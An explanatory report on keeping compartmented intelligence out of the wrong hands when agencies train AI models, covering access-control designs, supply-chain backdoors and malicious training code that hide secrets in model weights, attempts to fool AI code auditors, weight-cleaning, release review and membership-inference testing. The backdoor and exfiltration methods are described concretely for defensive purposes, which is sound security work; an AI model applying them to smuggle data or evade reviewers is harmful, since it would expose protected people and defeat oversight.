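When MIT Technology Review reported the Pentagon's plan, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned of a different danger, that a model trained on intelligence from human sources could reveal an operative's name to a part of the department that isn't allowed to know it. He thought it would be easier to keep the data off the public internet than to prevent this kind of internal leak.

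That seems right, because the network controls, guarded rooms and traffic caps all act at the enclave's boundary, and a colleague's question never crosses it. She has a clearance, a registered workstation and permission to use the model, and she may not even be looking for the name.

Agencies divide sensitive intelligence into compartments, so two analysts who both have top secret clearance may still be barred from reading each other's files.

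When someone opens a report on an ordinary file server, the server checks her name against the report's list of authorised readers. This check doesn't work for a trained model because training mixes the reports together. The training job reads them in batches, and each batch adjusts weights that earlier batches have already changed. No weight belongs to a single report, and no list records which reports influenced which weights. When an analyst later asks a question, the program computes the answer from the weights without opening a document, so the server has no document permissions to check.

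According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities after training without damaging the model.

Permissions can disappear even before training starts, when staff copy the documents into a training set. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets companies adapt a model to their own files, takes a snapshot of those files. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice about the preview version, says that data-loss-prevention rules on the originals don't apply to the snapshot. The snapshot also doesn't reflect later changes, so the customer has to retrain if someone corrects a file.

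### Keeping departments apart

| Remedy | What limits a user | How to withdraw a document | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per classification level | Who may use the model | Retrain the model | Ignores compartments within a level |
| One adapter per compartment | Which adapters the system loads | Retrain that adapter | Users with several compartments need combinations |
| Retrieval with permission checks | The permissions on each document | Delete it from the index | The model learns nothing from the documents |
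| Refusals trained into a shared model | The model's answers | Retrain and test again | The secrets stay in the weights |

**Separate models.** The simplest rule is that people may use a model only if they are allowed to read everything in its training data. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft argue for this in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), after extracting confidential data from AI assistants. Microsoft uses their approach in Copilot Tuning, where, according to the company, only members of security groups chosen by the customer can use a tuned model.

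Training one model per classification level follows the rule only if everyone at that level may read everything at that level. It would keep the operative's name from someone with a secret clearance, but not from someone with a top secret clearance whose department isn't allowed to see it. To protect compartments this way, the agency needs a model for each group of people with identical access, and small groups may not have enough data to train one.

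**Separate adapters.** Adapters reduce the resources this takes because all groups can share a base model that contains no secrets. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules. When a user logs in, the system looks up her permissions and loads only the matching adapter. The other adapters aren't used, so their contents can't influence the answer, whatever she asks. This is a much stronger guarantee than relying on the model to refuse, though it fails if she can log in as somebody else.

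The team tested the method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. An auditor could identify the active adapter almost perfectly, which confirmed that the system was switching adapters correctly.

Users with access to two or more groups were harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of combining adapters and measured how much better the model answered questions when it had the right adapters than when it had the wrong ones. A small gap means that the combination has lost much of what the adapters learned. These are the results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and two groups:

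| Method | Gap in exact answers |
|---|---|
| Load both adapters and average their effects | 0.20 |
| Merge the two adapters into one file | 0.18 |
| Train a new adapter on both groups' documents | 0.59 |

Training a new adapter for each combination of compartments was clearly best, but the number of combinations can grow very quickly. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations, and each compartment's documents would go into 512 training runs. The adapters would take up about 8 terabytes at the size in the agency's example. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations. They also concede that their method doesn't support deep hierarchies with overlapping permissions. Intelligence agencies are generally organised this way.

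*FlexOlmo* (2025) offers a possible solution. It trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, on each closed dataset, and an operator can switch experts on or off without further training. Combining these experts with one trained on public data improved results by 41% on average, and the method beat earlier ways of merging models by 10%. The experiments used stand-ins for private datasets and mainly measured how useful the combined model was, so the method still needs testing against people trying to extract secrets.

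**Retrieval.** The agency can also leave the reports out of training. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant reports, discards those she isn't allowed to read and puts the rest in the model's prompt. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) describes such a design, in which each document and each user has a clearance level and each role has a list of documents. Microsoft's standard Copilot also shows users only the company data they can already open, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

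Document permissions still apply here because the system checks them every time a user asks a question. If the agency withdraws an analyst's access to a document, the model can't use it to answer her next question. The method still depends on correct labels, and it can fail in a shared conversation if the model answers one participant using a file that another isn't allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues propose using a document only if everyone in the conversation is allowed to see it.

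Retrieval also can't make the model write like the agency's analysts, which was the purpose of training it. Microsoft recommends tuning for specialised fields where retrieval alone isn't enough.

**Refusals by role.** Other researchers try to make one shared model answer according to the user's rank. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle signal to each question, based on who is asking, and train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorised user. They report substantial improvements. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares written instructions, a separate checking step and special training, and warns that models that seem to respect permissions can fail on real data or detailed rules. Jayaraman and colleagues found that controlling access with instructions alone was ineffective.

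Even a good refusal rate doesn't protect secrets well enough. If a model wrongly answers one forbidden question in 1,000, an office that asks 10,000 such questions a year, most of them innocently, will get about ten answers it shouldn't have. Refusals could reasonably back up another control, but they shouldn't be the only protection for an operative's name.

For the example agency, combining an adapter with retrieval looks best. The agency could take reports that every intended user may read, replace the names in them, and train one adapter on the result so that the model learns the analysts' style. Retrieval would then supply the restricted facts, one permitted document at a time. The operative's name would stay in a file with a list of authorised readers and never enter the weights.

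## How training code can hide data in a model

A model retains some of its training text even when everyone involved is honest. Malicious training code can make it retain far more, choose which records to keep, and store them so that one particular person can extract them. The code writes the model to the output folder, as it is supposed to, and the agency then carries the file out itself, so the code doesn't need a network connection or a USB port.

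### An author who never enters the building

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) gives the standard description of this threat. A client with confidential data runs training code that an outsider wrote. The outsider can't watch the run or communicate with the code, and the client afterwards erases everything except the finished model. The client tests the model on examples held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy is high and not much lower than on the training examples. The outsider then gets either the model file or only permission to query the model.

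The code therefore has to hide the data in the model without spoiling the test results. This is possible because models usually have much more capacity than their task requires. Song and colleagues tried four methods on classifiers for images and text.

**Low-order bits.** A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and the last bits barely affect its value, like the final digits of 0.73518264. The training code trains a model normally, compresses and encrypts some of the training data, and overwrites the last bits of every weight with the result. The code's author later reads those bits and decrypts them.

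**Correlated weights.** Training normally minimises the model's error plus a small penalty, called a regularisation term, that discourages needlessly complicated models. Malicious code adds another term,

*C* = −λ × |correlation(θ, *s*)|,

where θ is the list of weights, *s* is a list of secret values and λ sets the strength of the pull. Training lowers *C* by making the weights resemble the secrets. If *s* is the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the weights become a rough, rescaled copy of the photograph.

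Training code can hide data in the **signs** of a model's weights, with a positive weight standing for 1 and a negative one for 0. The code penalises each weight whose sign doesn't match the secret data, until most signs match.

The code adds **synthetic examples** to the training data and encodes the secret in their labels. For a classifier that sorts faces by gender, it might add a black image with a single bright pixel, labelled "male" for 1 or "female" for 0. Nothing in the image predicts the label, so the model has to memorise it. The code's author later generates the same images, submits them to the trained model and reads the secret from the labels it returns.

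One of the test models sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. It had 2.6 million weights of 32 bits each, and the team could overwrite 22 bits in each weight:

2,600,000 × 22 bits = 57.2 million bits, or about 7 megabytes.

That was enough for 70% of the roughly 10,000 training documents in compressed form. The other methods recovered less:

| Method | What the author needs | What she recovers | Recovered words that were in the original | Change in accuracy, in points |
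|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | The model file | 70% of the documents | All | +0.02 |
| Correlated weights | The model file | The first 100 words of about 1,300 documents | 85% | −0.16 |
| Signs | The model file | The first 100 words of about 1,530 documents | 71% | −0.09 |
| Synthetic examples | Answers to questions | The first 100 words of 79 documents | 99% | About −0.6 |

None of these accuracy changes would make a client suspicious. The method that uses synthetic examples recovers the least data, but it works even if the agency never releases the weights. The team recovered 17 faces from the gender classifier, which reveals one bit per answer. Each face had 2,500 pixels at 4 bits each, so recovering them all took 170,000 queries. An operator who limits and logs queries could probably stop extraction on that scale, but not the theft of a single name.

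### How much fits

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers. One spare bit in each of 7 billion weights holds

7,000,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000,000 bytes, or 875 megabytes.

This is about 150 million English words without compression, far more than most secret files contain. The hypothetical agency's field reports compress to about 1 kilobyte each, so 875,000 of them would fit. The agency's adapter has 4 billion weights, which could hold 500,000 reports at one bit per weight, or all two million at four bits.

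Most large models now use 16 bits per weight rather than 32, which leaves fewer spare bits. But engineers often round finished models to 4 bits per weight, so assuming one spare bit per weight seems cautious. A careful thief would need even less space, because her code can search the archive during training and keep only the informants' names.

### Three attacks through the supply chain

The client in Song and colleagues' scenario knew that an outsider had written the training code. But three papers from 2026 put the malicious code in components that engineers may install without thinking of them as training code.

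In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (April 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues put a backdoor in the program files that come with many open models and define their structure. They found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such files. In their attack, the victim's own training scripts are clean and the computers are offline. The attacker never gets the weights and can only query the finished model.

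During training, the malicious file searches the text for strings that look like secrets, such as access keys or phone numbers. It numbers each one and trains the model to reveal it when asked a question containing that number. The reply includes a check code, which lets the attacker distinguish a real secret from one the model made up. A secret that appears only once would normally be lost among the rest of the training text, so the file stores and repeats it. Without this repetition, the success rate in one test fell from 99.75% to zero. The file also keeps the extra training out of the error figure that engineers watch.

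Li and colleagues planted invented secrets in three datasets, where they made up about 0.37% of the text. A model with 3 billion weights reproduced 98% to 100% of the secrets exactly, and did its real task at most 3% worse than an honestly trained model. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights gave similar results, except that one did 6% worse on a programming task. The method doesn't scale to a whole archive, since models reproduce a smaller share of the secrets when there are more of them. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the 3-billion-weight model reproduced only 67% of them and an 8-billion-weight model 85%.

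An informant's name looks less distinctive than an access key, but it would be easy to find in a standard form that always puts it after the same heading. Anyone allowed to query the model could then collect the names, including an analyst from a department that isn't supposed to know them.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on the runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Runtimes accept extensions from other developers because no single supplier can support every chip. For speed, these extensions often work directly on the weights in memory. In the attack, a malicious extension steals the training recipe, meaning settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The recipe belongs to the AI company, so the company has its own reason to worry about what runs in the enclave.

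The recipe takes up 14 bits. The extension spreads each bit over 1,024 large weights and shifts each weight by at most half a millionth, in a pattern that depends on a secret number. Someone who knows the number can read the bit by adding up the shifts, though no single shift reveals it. In 57 runs on five language models, Rahaman and colleagues recovered every bit correctly. A second version trains the model to answer innocent-looking questions with code words, so someone can recover the data by asking nine questions, without access to the weights.

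The same technique could carry a small number of field reports. At one bit per 1,024 weights, the agency's adapter has room for 3.9 million bits, or about 490 compressed reports. The real figure would be lower because the technique uses only the larger weights. Nobody has tested it with this much data.

In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (July 2026), Kim, Takahashi and colleagues hid the code for their method, GradLock, in a convenient training toolkit. GradLock copies training images into part of the model's final layers before training starts, then prevents training from changing those weights. The rest of the model learns to compensate for them. The team stored 100 small colour images or handwritten digits in each of several common image models and recovered them almost perfectly in under a second. Accuracy hardly changed at the default setting, but models with narrow final layers lost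 more than 7 points.

Kim and colleagues name trusted research environments, enclaves where approved researchers analyse confidential records, as a likely target. Reviewers there usually look for attempts to smuggle out files and may not examine what an approved model's weights contain.

### Reading and signing the code

Song and colleagues warned that manually inspecting training code before running it might not reveal bad intent. A malicious regularisation term looks much like an ordinary one, and honest engineers also add altered or invented examples to their training data.

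Later tests support the warning. Kim and colleagues gave their toolkit to 30 final-year software students as part of a face-recognition assignment. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with the help of an AI review tool. The students knew little about deep learning, so this is weak evidence about professional reviewers. More worryingly, in Li and colleagues' tests, four code scanners raised no alerts, and 30 audits by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all missed the theft. The AI auditors described the code as non-standard engineering or data maintenance. Newer models may do better, and the team concedes that a person who traced the data through the code step by step might find the attack.

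The signing rule and the ban on interactive coding in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keep a program from changing after its review, but they don't improve the review. The list of approved software also has to be detailed enough, because the NIST control behind the SL5 rule lets an organisation approve either whole applications or individual libraries, scripts and drivers. If the agency approves "the training program" as one item, a runtime extension could enter as part of it.

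Running less outside code would probably help more than reviewing it more closely. Li and colleagues recommend refusing, by default, program files that come with a model. The agency could accept only the weights from the supplier and load them with its own code for a standard design. This is practical for many open models. A company with a secret design would have to let cleared reviewers read its code, or write them a version that contains only what is necessary.

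Rahaman and colleagues also suggest repeating a sample of training steps on an independent runtime and comparing the results. Their extension changes the weights only once, at the end of training, so the sample would have to include the last step. Even runtimes that haven't been tampered with differ slightly in their rounding, which could hide changes this small. And if the malicious instructions are in the training code, both runtimes will execute them and the results will match.

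### Screening what comes in

Under the SL5 standard, everything from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools check it there for malicious content, with stricter thresholds for training data and infrastructure code. People review at least a sample of what the tools flag or can't process.

This arrangement suits known malware and obviously poisoned data, but it would do little against Li and colleagues' file, which set off none of the scanners and so would never reach a human reviewer at this stage. Only the separate testing of code for the innermost area could still catch it. The draft concedes that even the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and calls for more research.

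The SL5 draft also warns that an incoming file may contain text meant to mislead an AI code reviewer. An agency that uses AI reviewers should therefore treat a reviewer's approval as one piece of evidence and not let the reviewer admit files by itself.

### Cleaning the weights before release

The agency can also alter the finished weights in the hope of destroying whatever is hidden in them. For low-order bits this works very well. Song and colleagues suggested overwriting them with random noise, which costs the model nothing for the same reason that the theft costs nothing. The newer methods are more durable:

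| How the code hid the data | Clearing the last bits | Rounding to 8 bits | Removing the smallest weights | Further training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| (A)iSpy, spread over 1,024 weights | Intact | Not reported | Intact with half of the weights removed | Intact after 200 passes |
| (A)iSpy, trained code words | Intact | Not reported | Damaged by heavy removal | Intact after 5 passes, damaged from 10 |
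| GradLock | Intact | Recognisable | Recognisable after removing 30% | Recognisable after 20 passes |

Some of these tests favoured the attacker. (A)iSpy hides its bits in the largest weights, so removing the smallest ones was unlikely to damage the payload. Rounding to 8 bits typically changes a weight by much more than half a millionth, and might well erase the payload. GradLock's images were still recognisable after rounding, but images tolerate small errors better than compressed text files, which a single wrong bit can make unreadable. A thief who wants text would have to add redundancy, which leaves room for fewer reports.

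Even so, cleaning can't guarantee much, and information theory gives the reason. Suppose the agency adds bell-shaped random noise with variance *N* to every weight, and the hidden signal has variance *S*. Each weight can then carry at most

½ × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits.

If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, *S*/*N* is 0.01 and the limit is 0.007 bits per weight. Over 4 billion weights, that is 29 million bits, or about 3,600 compressed reports. To leave room for only one report, the noise would have to be about 600 times as strong as the signal. That much noise would very likely ruin the model unless the signal was extremely faint.

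Rounding has a similar limit. An adapter with 4 billion weights still takes up 2 gigabytes after rounding to 4 bits each, the same size as the compressed archive. A file holding the whole archive would no longer work as an adapter, but even such drastic rounding leaves a lot of room for hidden data.

Further training is better at removing trained answers, if the agency does enough of it. The agency should use different software on different machines for this, because a compromised runtime can hide the data again at the end. Kim and colleagues propose rearranging the weights so that the thief can't find the ones that hold the data, but they didn't test this. Brown and colleagues' similar defence against weight theft failed. A hidden payload could also include markers that let the thief restore the original order.

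Reviewers could also look for unusual patterns in the weights. Song and colleagues found that the correlation method visibly distorts the distribution of the weights, while the synthetic examples leave no visible trace. Kim and colleagues compared 30 models that contained hidden images with 30 clean ones and concluded that the two groups were hard to tell apart. But on one of their three datasets, the hidden images halved the spread of the weights, from 0.214 to 0.106. A reviewer might notice this with several clean models for comparison, which the agency could produce by training on invented reports with code it wrote itself.

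### Allowing only training that treats records alike

Hur, Kim and colleagues, in *DLBOX*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tried to restrict what training code can do. Their example is a start-up that trains a model on a hospital's scans and wants to keep its code secret from the hospital. They reason that honest training looks for patterns common to many records and has no reason to single one out. Their system, DLBox, therefore enforces three rules:

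- Every record goes through the same preparation.
- The program calculates the error in the same way for every record, and derives all adjustments to the weights from these errors.
- Only these adjustments may change the model, and every record has to contribute.

The start-up's code runs in one area and the scans stay in another, inside a TEE. The code receives only a reference to each scan, not the scan itself, and can call a trusted library to perform operations on it. DLBox records the operations on every scan, compares these histories and releases the model only if training followed all three rules.

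The team measured how many training images a thief could take out in one model file. The dataset had 60,000 small pictures.

| Method of theft | Without DLBox | With DLBox |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the model file with images | 17,060 | 0 |
| Training the model to memorise images | 2,470 | 0 |
| Reconstructing images from gradients | About 3 | 0 |

DLBox lengthened training by 4% on average, which would add about 20 hours to a three-week run. The worst case was 38%, for a very small model. Language models took about 2% longer, but the largest one tested was 1.3 gigabytes, so the slowdown for a trillion-weight model is unknown.

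Nobody has tested DLBox against the three attacks from 2026, so these predictions are based on its design. It should stop GradLock, which has to copy images directly into the weights. It would probably also stop Li and colleagues' attack, which needs to store secrets and repeat them, because DLBox lets the error calculation use only the current records. It wouldn't stop (A)iSpy, because DLBox trusts the software library that does the calculations, which is the kind of place where a malicious runtime extension would sit.

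Hur and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They trusted the GPU, used an ordinary one without memory protection, and did not cover side channels, such as signals in the timing of operations. A thief who already knows part of a record can also write an error calculation that returns zero for every record without that part, so that only the chosen record affects the model. This passes the rules because the same calculation applies to every record. The team considers the harm limited because the thief needs prior knowledge. That seems too optimistic for an intelligence archive, where a thief might need to know only the heading that marks a report from an informant.

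The rules also exclude some legitimate techniques, such as showing the model rare kinds of record more often or blending two records into one. Developers need to see some data to debug their code, so DLBox lets the owner expose a limited number of records, which Hur and colleagues suggest should be tens to around a hundred. A hospital might accept that for scans without names, but an agency should use made-up reports instead.

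### Zero leakage and limited leakage

Hur and colleagues consider it impossible to stop all leaks, and they don't claim to do so. They argue that a useful model has to depend on its training data, so whoever receives the model also receives information about the data. With enough information from enough models, a malicious developer could reconstruct records. They give no proof of their own but refer to earlier work on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the result.

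The argument does rule out zero leakage, because a model that would be the same whatever the data contained has learned nothing from them. But this doesn't mean that anyone can reconstruct a record from every useful model. If the agency lets an outsider's code read the whole archive and return one yes-or-no answer, even malicious code can reveal only one bit, and a compressed report has about 8,000. Reconstruction requires enough information about a particular record, and an agency can limit that information, partly by counting how many models it releases.

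Differential privacy sets such a limit for a model. In Li and colleagues' test, a moderate setting cut the recovery of secrets to zero but also removed more than half of the improvement from training. The team warned that the malicious file could turn off the protection because both ran in the same program.

DLBox could close that loophole because it keeps the outsider's code away from the step that changes the weights. The trusted side could limit each record's contribution and add the noise at that step. Hur and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible extension but didn't build it. Combining DLBox with differential privacy looks like the most promising defence against malicious training code, if the agency can accept a weaker model.

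It would still protect someone who appears in hundreds of reports much less than someone who appears in one, if the limit applies to each report separately. This is another reason to replace names before training, because the training code then never reads the real names and can't hide them in the model.

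## Deciding whether a model may leave

Even if the agency trusts its training code, someone still has to decide whether the adapter may leave the enclave. Much of the published experience with such decisions comes from trusted research environments, which are enclaves where approved researchers analyse health, tax or school records. Everything a researcher wants to take out goes through an airlock, a review that ends in release, revision or refusal.

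### How an airlock works

The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee runs one of these environments and has a written procedure for AI models. As of September 2025, HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* described roughly these steps:

1. Before the project starts, the researcher may have to fill in a triage form about the planned model and whether she will want to take it out. Staff return to the form if her plans change.
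2. When the model is ready, she requests its release, as she would for any other output.
3. Staff assess the risks around the model. They check that she understands them, how the training data were pseudonymised, and whether the contracts, ethical approval and data protection paperwork are in order.
4. A technical expert attacks the model with full access to its weights. A second AI model, built for this purpose, tries to recover information about the training data, and the expert reports the risk in numbers, using the worst case.
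5. Staff weigh the attack report together with the form and with facts such as the model's accuracy and file size. HIC reserves the right to refuse.

Full access is the right choice in step 4 because whoever receives the file will also have full access. Step 1 may save the most trouble, because if nobody asks about release until the model is finished, the only remedies left are to retrain it or restrict who may use it.

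HIC treats a transfer between two projects inside its environment as an export followed by an import. An intelligence agency could sensibly do the same for transfers between compartments.

Eastern England SDE (2026), which published its own procedure in March, also asks researchers to document a model's purpose and training before they request its release. Its output checkers then review the test results and decide whether the model can leave, needs revision or is too risky.

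### Why rules made for tables fail

Airlocks were designed for tables and charts. *Output your results*, NHS England's instructions for its secure data environment, tells researchers to round counts above 10 to the nearest 5, leave out raw patient data and use one of about a dozen file formats, such as CSV or PDF. The rules are meant to stop a table from showing, for example, that exactly one accountant in a small town died of a rare illness, which would identify her to anyone who knew her. A trained checker can quickly spot a table cell that reveals this.

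Reviewers can't check an adapter for small counts as they would a table, because its 4 billion numbers are weights, not counts of people. Restricting file formats doesn't help much either, because a program can write weights to a CSV file as easily as it can write a table.

A trained model needs more scrutiny before release than regression results do, although the two look similar. A regression uses a handful of coefficients to summarise how, for example, age and income relate to illness. Checkers normally release these with little scrutiny because every coefficient depends on everybody in the data and none belongs to one person. The same is true of a model's weights, but *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, explains why it would be a mistake to treat the two alike. A regression describes a general relationship, while people usually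 train a model to predict individual cases accurately, and they may give it millions of weights to do so. With that many weights, the model can fit unusual people's data closely enough to reveal information about them.

Disclosure is also harder to define. A reconstructed scan of a rare tumour may differ from the original in every pixel and still be recognisable to the doctors who treated the patient. According to Ritchie and colleagues, computer scientists tend to ask how often an attack really succeeds, whereas the people who run these environments worry that someone could think they had identified a person. The two groups have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

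Deliberate smuggling also becomes more attractive. Hiding a few rows in a regression table takes effort and gains a researcher little, because she has already seen the data. A complete image or genome is worth stealing, and a model file is large enough to hold one. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that managers had no clear way to check for this. Most of the tests below would not detect it either, because they measure how a model behaves, which hidden data need not affect.

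Reviewers can spend weeks checking a finished model because requests to export one are rare, whereas a statistician may ask to export dozens of tables.

### British and Finnish practice

GRAIMATTER, a British project led from Dundee, wrote the first detailed advice on releasing models. The advice, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), starts from the finding that a person can't tell whether a model is safe by looking at it. It recommends that environments discuss the risk with researchers at the start, keep a snapshot of the software that produced each released model, have people trained in machine learning carry out the checks, and charge researchers for this work.

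Its most useful recommendation is probably to set aside some of the data and never give it to the research team. Staff can then compare how the model behaves on records it was trained on and on similar records it wasn't. Without this comparison group, a later test is hard to interpret.

The project also suggested some quick checks, one of which is that a model file should be orders of magnitude smaller than its training data. The hypothetical agency's adapter fails this check because it takes up 8 gigabytes and the field reports take up only 6. Most large language models adapted to a small archive would fail too. Failing doesn't prove that a model leaks, but it means that nobody can approve it on the basis of its size.

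The team also produced software, now called SACRO-ML, which *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced as AI-SDC. One part warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model, and another tests the finished model by attacking it. A model that triggers no warning still needs testing, because GRAIMATTER's experiments found many settings that seemed safe on one dataset and were highly unsafe on another.

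Eastern England SDE uses these tools, and HIC lists the project among its sources. SACRO has since improved support for PyTorch, a software library that many language-model developers use. But the work began with medical records in rows and columns, and Ritchie and colleagues explicitly excluded large language models. An agency would need to add its own tests, such as attempts to extract whole passages.

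Members of the GRAIMATTER team have expanded their advice into a framework, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026). It lists 28 practical statements for six phases of a project, from design to release. Each statement has a person responsible and a grade of "must", "should" or "could". The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model trained on informants' reports would presumably be in the top tier on both counts.

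Finland relies more on paperwork. Brännvall and colleagues report that Findata, the authority that lets researchers reuse Finnish health and social data, has them complete a 28-question form before they export a model. The form covers the model, its training data, its performance, its intended use and whether anyone has tested its resistance to attacks. Findata then makes what it calls a risk-based assessment. The answers may be enough for a small medical model with a few dozen weights, but they are weak evidence that a large one is safe to export.

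### The European draft guidelines

Reviewers' work would be easier if a regulator said what they had to prove. In Europe, truly anonymous data fall outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a hospital may freely share a model that it can show is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, has drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explain how to decide whether data are anonymous and cover AI models. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July, with public comments due by 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the text may still change. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, but a defence agency could use much of the same reasoning.

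The board treats a model as an aggregate of its training data that someone could prompt to draw conclusions about a person. A conclusion counts against the model if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on their own data rather than on general knowledge. For example, a model that states a smoker's diagnosis is using her own data, but a model that predicts a raised risk of heart disease because she is 60 and smokes is using general knowledge, even if she was in the training data.

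When nobody can trace how a model reached a conclusion, the draft suggests comparing two versions of the model, one made with the person's records and one without. The hospital checks whether the conclusion can be drawn only from the first. This definition is clear but expensive to apply. The agency would need a separate training run for every person in two million reports.

Under this standard, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every individual in it, and an attack can count as successful if it works against just one. But if an attacker's guesses are right for one employee in a large company and he can't tell which one, the EDPB doesn't consider that employee identified.

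Whether data are anonymous also depends on who receives them. A company that trains a model on a phone operator's records may be unable to identify the customers. But if the company publishes the model, the operator can download it, and the operator knows who the customers are. A contract that forbids trying to identify anyone may help, but the board won't accept it as a substitute for technical protection.

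The draft tells a reviewer what to prove but not what evidence is enough. Brännvall and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, point out that it doesn't explain how to design a test or how far to trust the result. They also note that it doesn't say whether a hospital should assess a model's weights or its answers, and that it never mentions secure research environments, airlocks or differential privacy.

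### Three kinds of evidence

To fill part of that gap, Brännvall and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might have into three kinds.

| Kind | Example | What it tells a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Training with differential privacy | Leakage is below a stated limit, whatever attack anyone tries |
| Empirical | A membership inference test | What one particular attack found |
| Indirect | Findata's form | Whether the risk is likely to be high or low |

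Indirect evidence is the easiest to gather, so it makes sense to start there. One useful sign is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A large gap means the model has retained details of individual records. A small gap is encouraging but doesn't rule out leakage, because the gap is an average and the model may have memorised a few unusual records in full.

The European standard requires that every individual be safe. No indirect evidence can show this for a model with billions of weights, so the agency also has to run tests.

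### What a clean test result is worth

To test a model with membership inference, the agency sets aside a random sample of reports before training. After training, the tester runs the held-out reports and the training reports through the model and flags those it predicts unusually well. If she flags training reports much more often than held-out ones, the model leaks information about which reports it was trained on.

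The random sample is important because if the comparison reports come from a later year, a program can tell the two groups apart by their dates, and the test will seem to detect leaks even in a model that leaks nothing. Researchers found this flaw in eight published collections of test data for large models, where an attack that made no use of the model did better than the attacks being evaluated.

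Now suppose the test wrongly flags one report in a thousand, and the tester applies it to 1,000 training reports. She should expect one flag by pure chance. Brännvall and colleagues worked out how many it would take to raise suspicion. Three or more flags would turn up by chance in 8% of tests on a perfectly safe model, and four or more in 1.9%. By the usual 5% rule, she therefore needs four. If the attack recognises every report that leaks, her chance of noticing a problem is:

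| Reports that leak, out of 1,000 | Chance of at least four flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

So the test will probably miss one or two leaking reports, and one may be enough to get an informant killed. Real attacks also miss some of the reports that leak. If the attack catches only one in ten, 67 of the 1,000 reports have to leak before the tester can rely on noticing the leak.

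Testing more reports has a limited benefit. With 100,000 reports, the test requires 118 flags and can reliably detect leakage only if about 36 or more reports leak, which is a much smaller share than before but a larger number. By the same calculation, about 150 would have to leak in a test of all two million field reports, even with a perfect attack. The agency can instead lower the rate of false flags, but it must then test many more of the reports it set aside to measure that rate.

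Attacks can also succeed far more often on some records than on average. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack identified 4% of the training records overall, with one false flag per thousand, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

The measured leakage also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. The best established attacks train extra models, called reference models, to learn how well a model normally predicts reports it was trained on and reports it wasn't. On one set of images, an attack with 64 reference models identified 12.9% of the training records at a 1% false-flag rate. With eight, it identified 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on a statistical choice, so a tester who used fewer models to save money could have reported less than a quarter of the leakage found with 64.

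Training 64 reference models is infeasible for a trillion-weight model but may be feasible for an adapter. Each reference model trains on half of the reports, so its run takes about half as long as the real one. If the real run takes three weeks on a server with eight GPUs, 64 reference adapters would cost about $258,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Sixteen such servers could finish them in six weeks. That seems reasonable for an archive whose loss could lead to deaths.

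The agency can also measure how sensitive its test is by adding canaries, which are made-up reports about informants who don't exist, to the training data. If the test can't find the canaries, its failure to find real reports means very little. That failure is better evidence if the test finds most of the canaries and they are at least as unusual as the real reports most at risk.

Testers should be independent of the team that wants the model released. They should choose the attack and the pass mark before they see any results, because someone who tries ten attacks and reports only the most favourable result can make almost any model look safe. The agency has to keep the original reports until the tests are finished, since nobody can repeat the tests once the reports are deleted.

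### Differential privacy

Tests can only find the leaks that known attacks exploit. A released model can't be recalled, and somebody may invent a better attack in five years. Of the three kinds of evidence, only differential privacy also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose *D* is the full set of reports and *D*′ is the same set without one report. The training program *A* involves some randomness, so it could produce many different models from either set. It satisfies differential privacy if, for every collection *S* of possible models,

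Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. In words, leaving out one report hardly changes the chance of any result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny probability with which the limit may fail.

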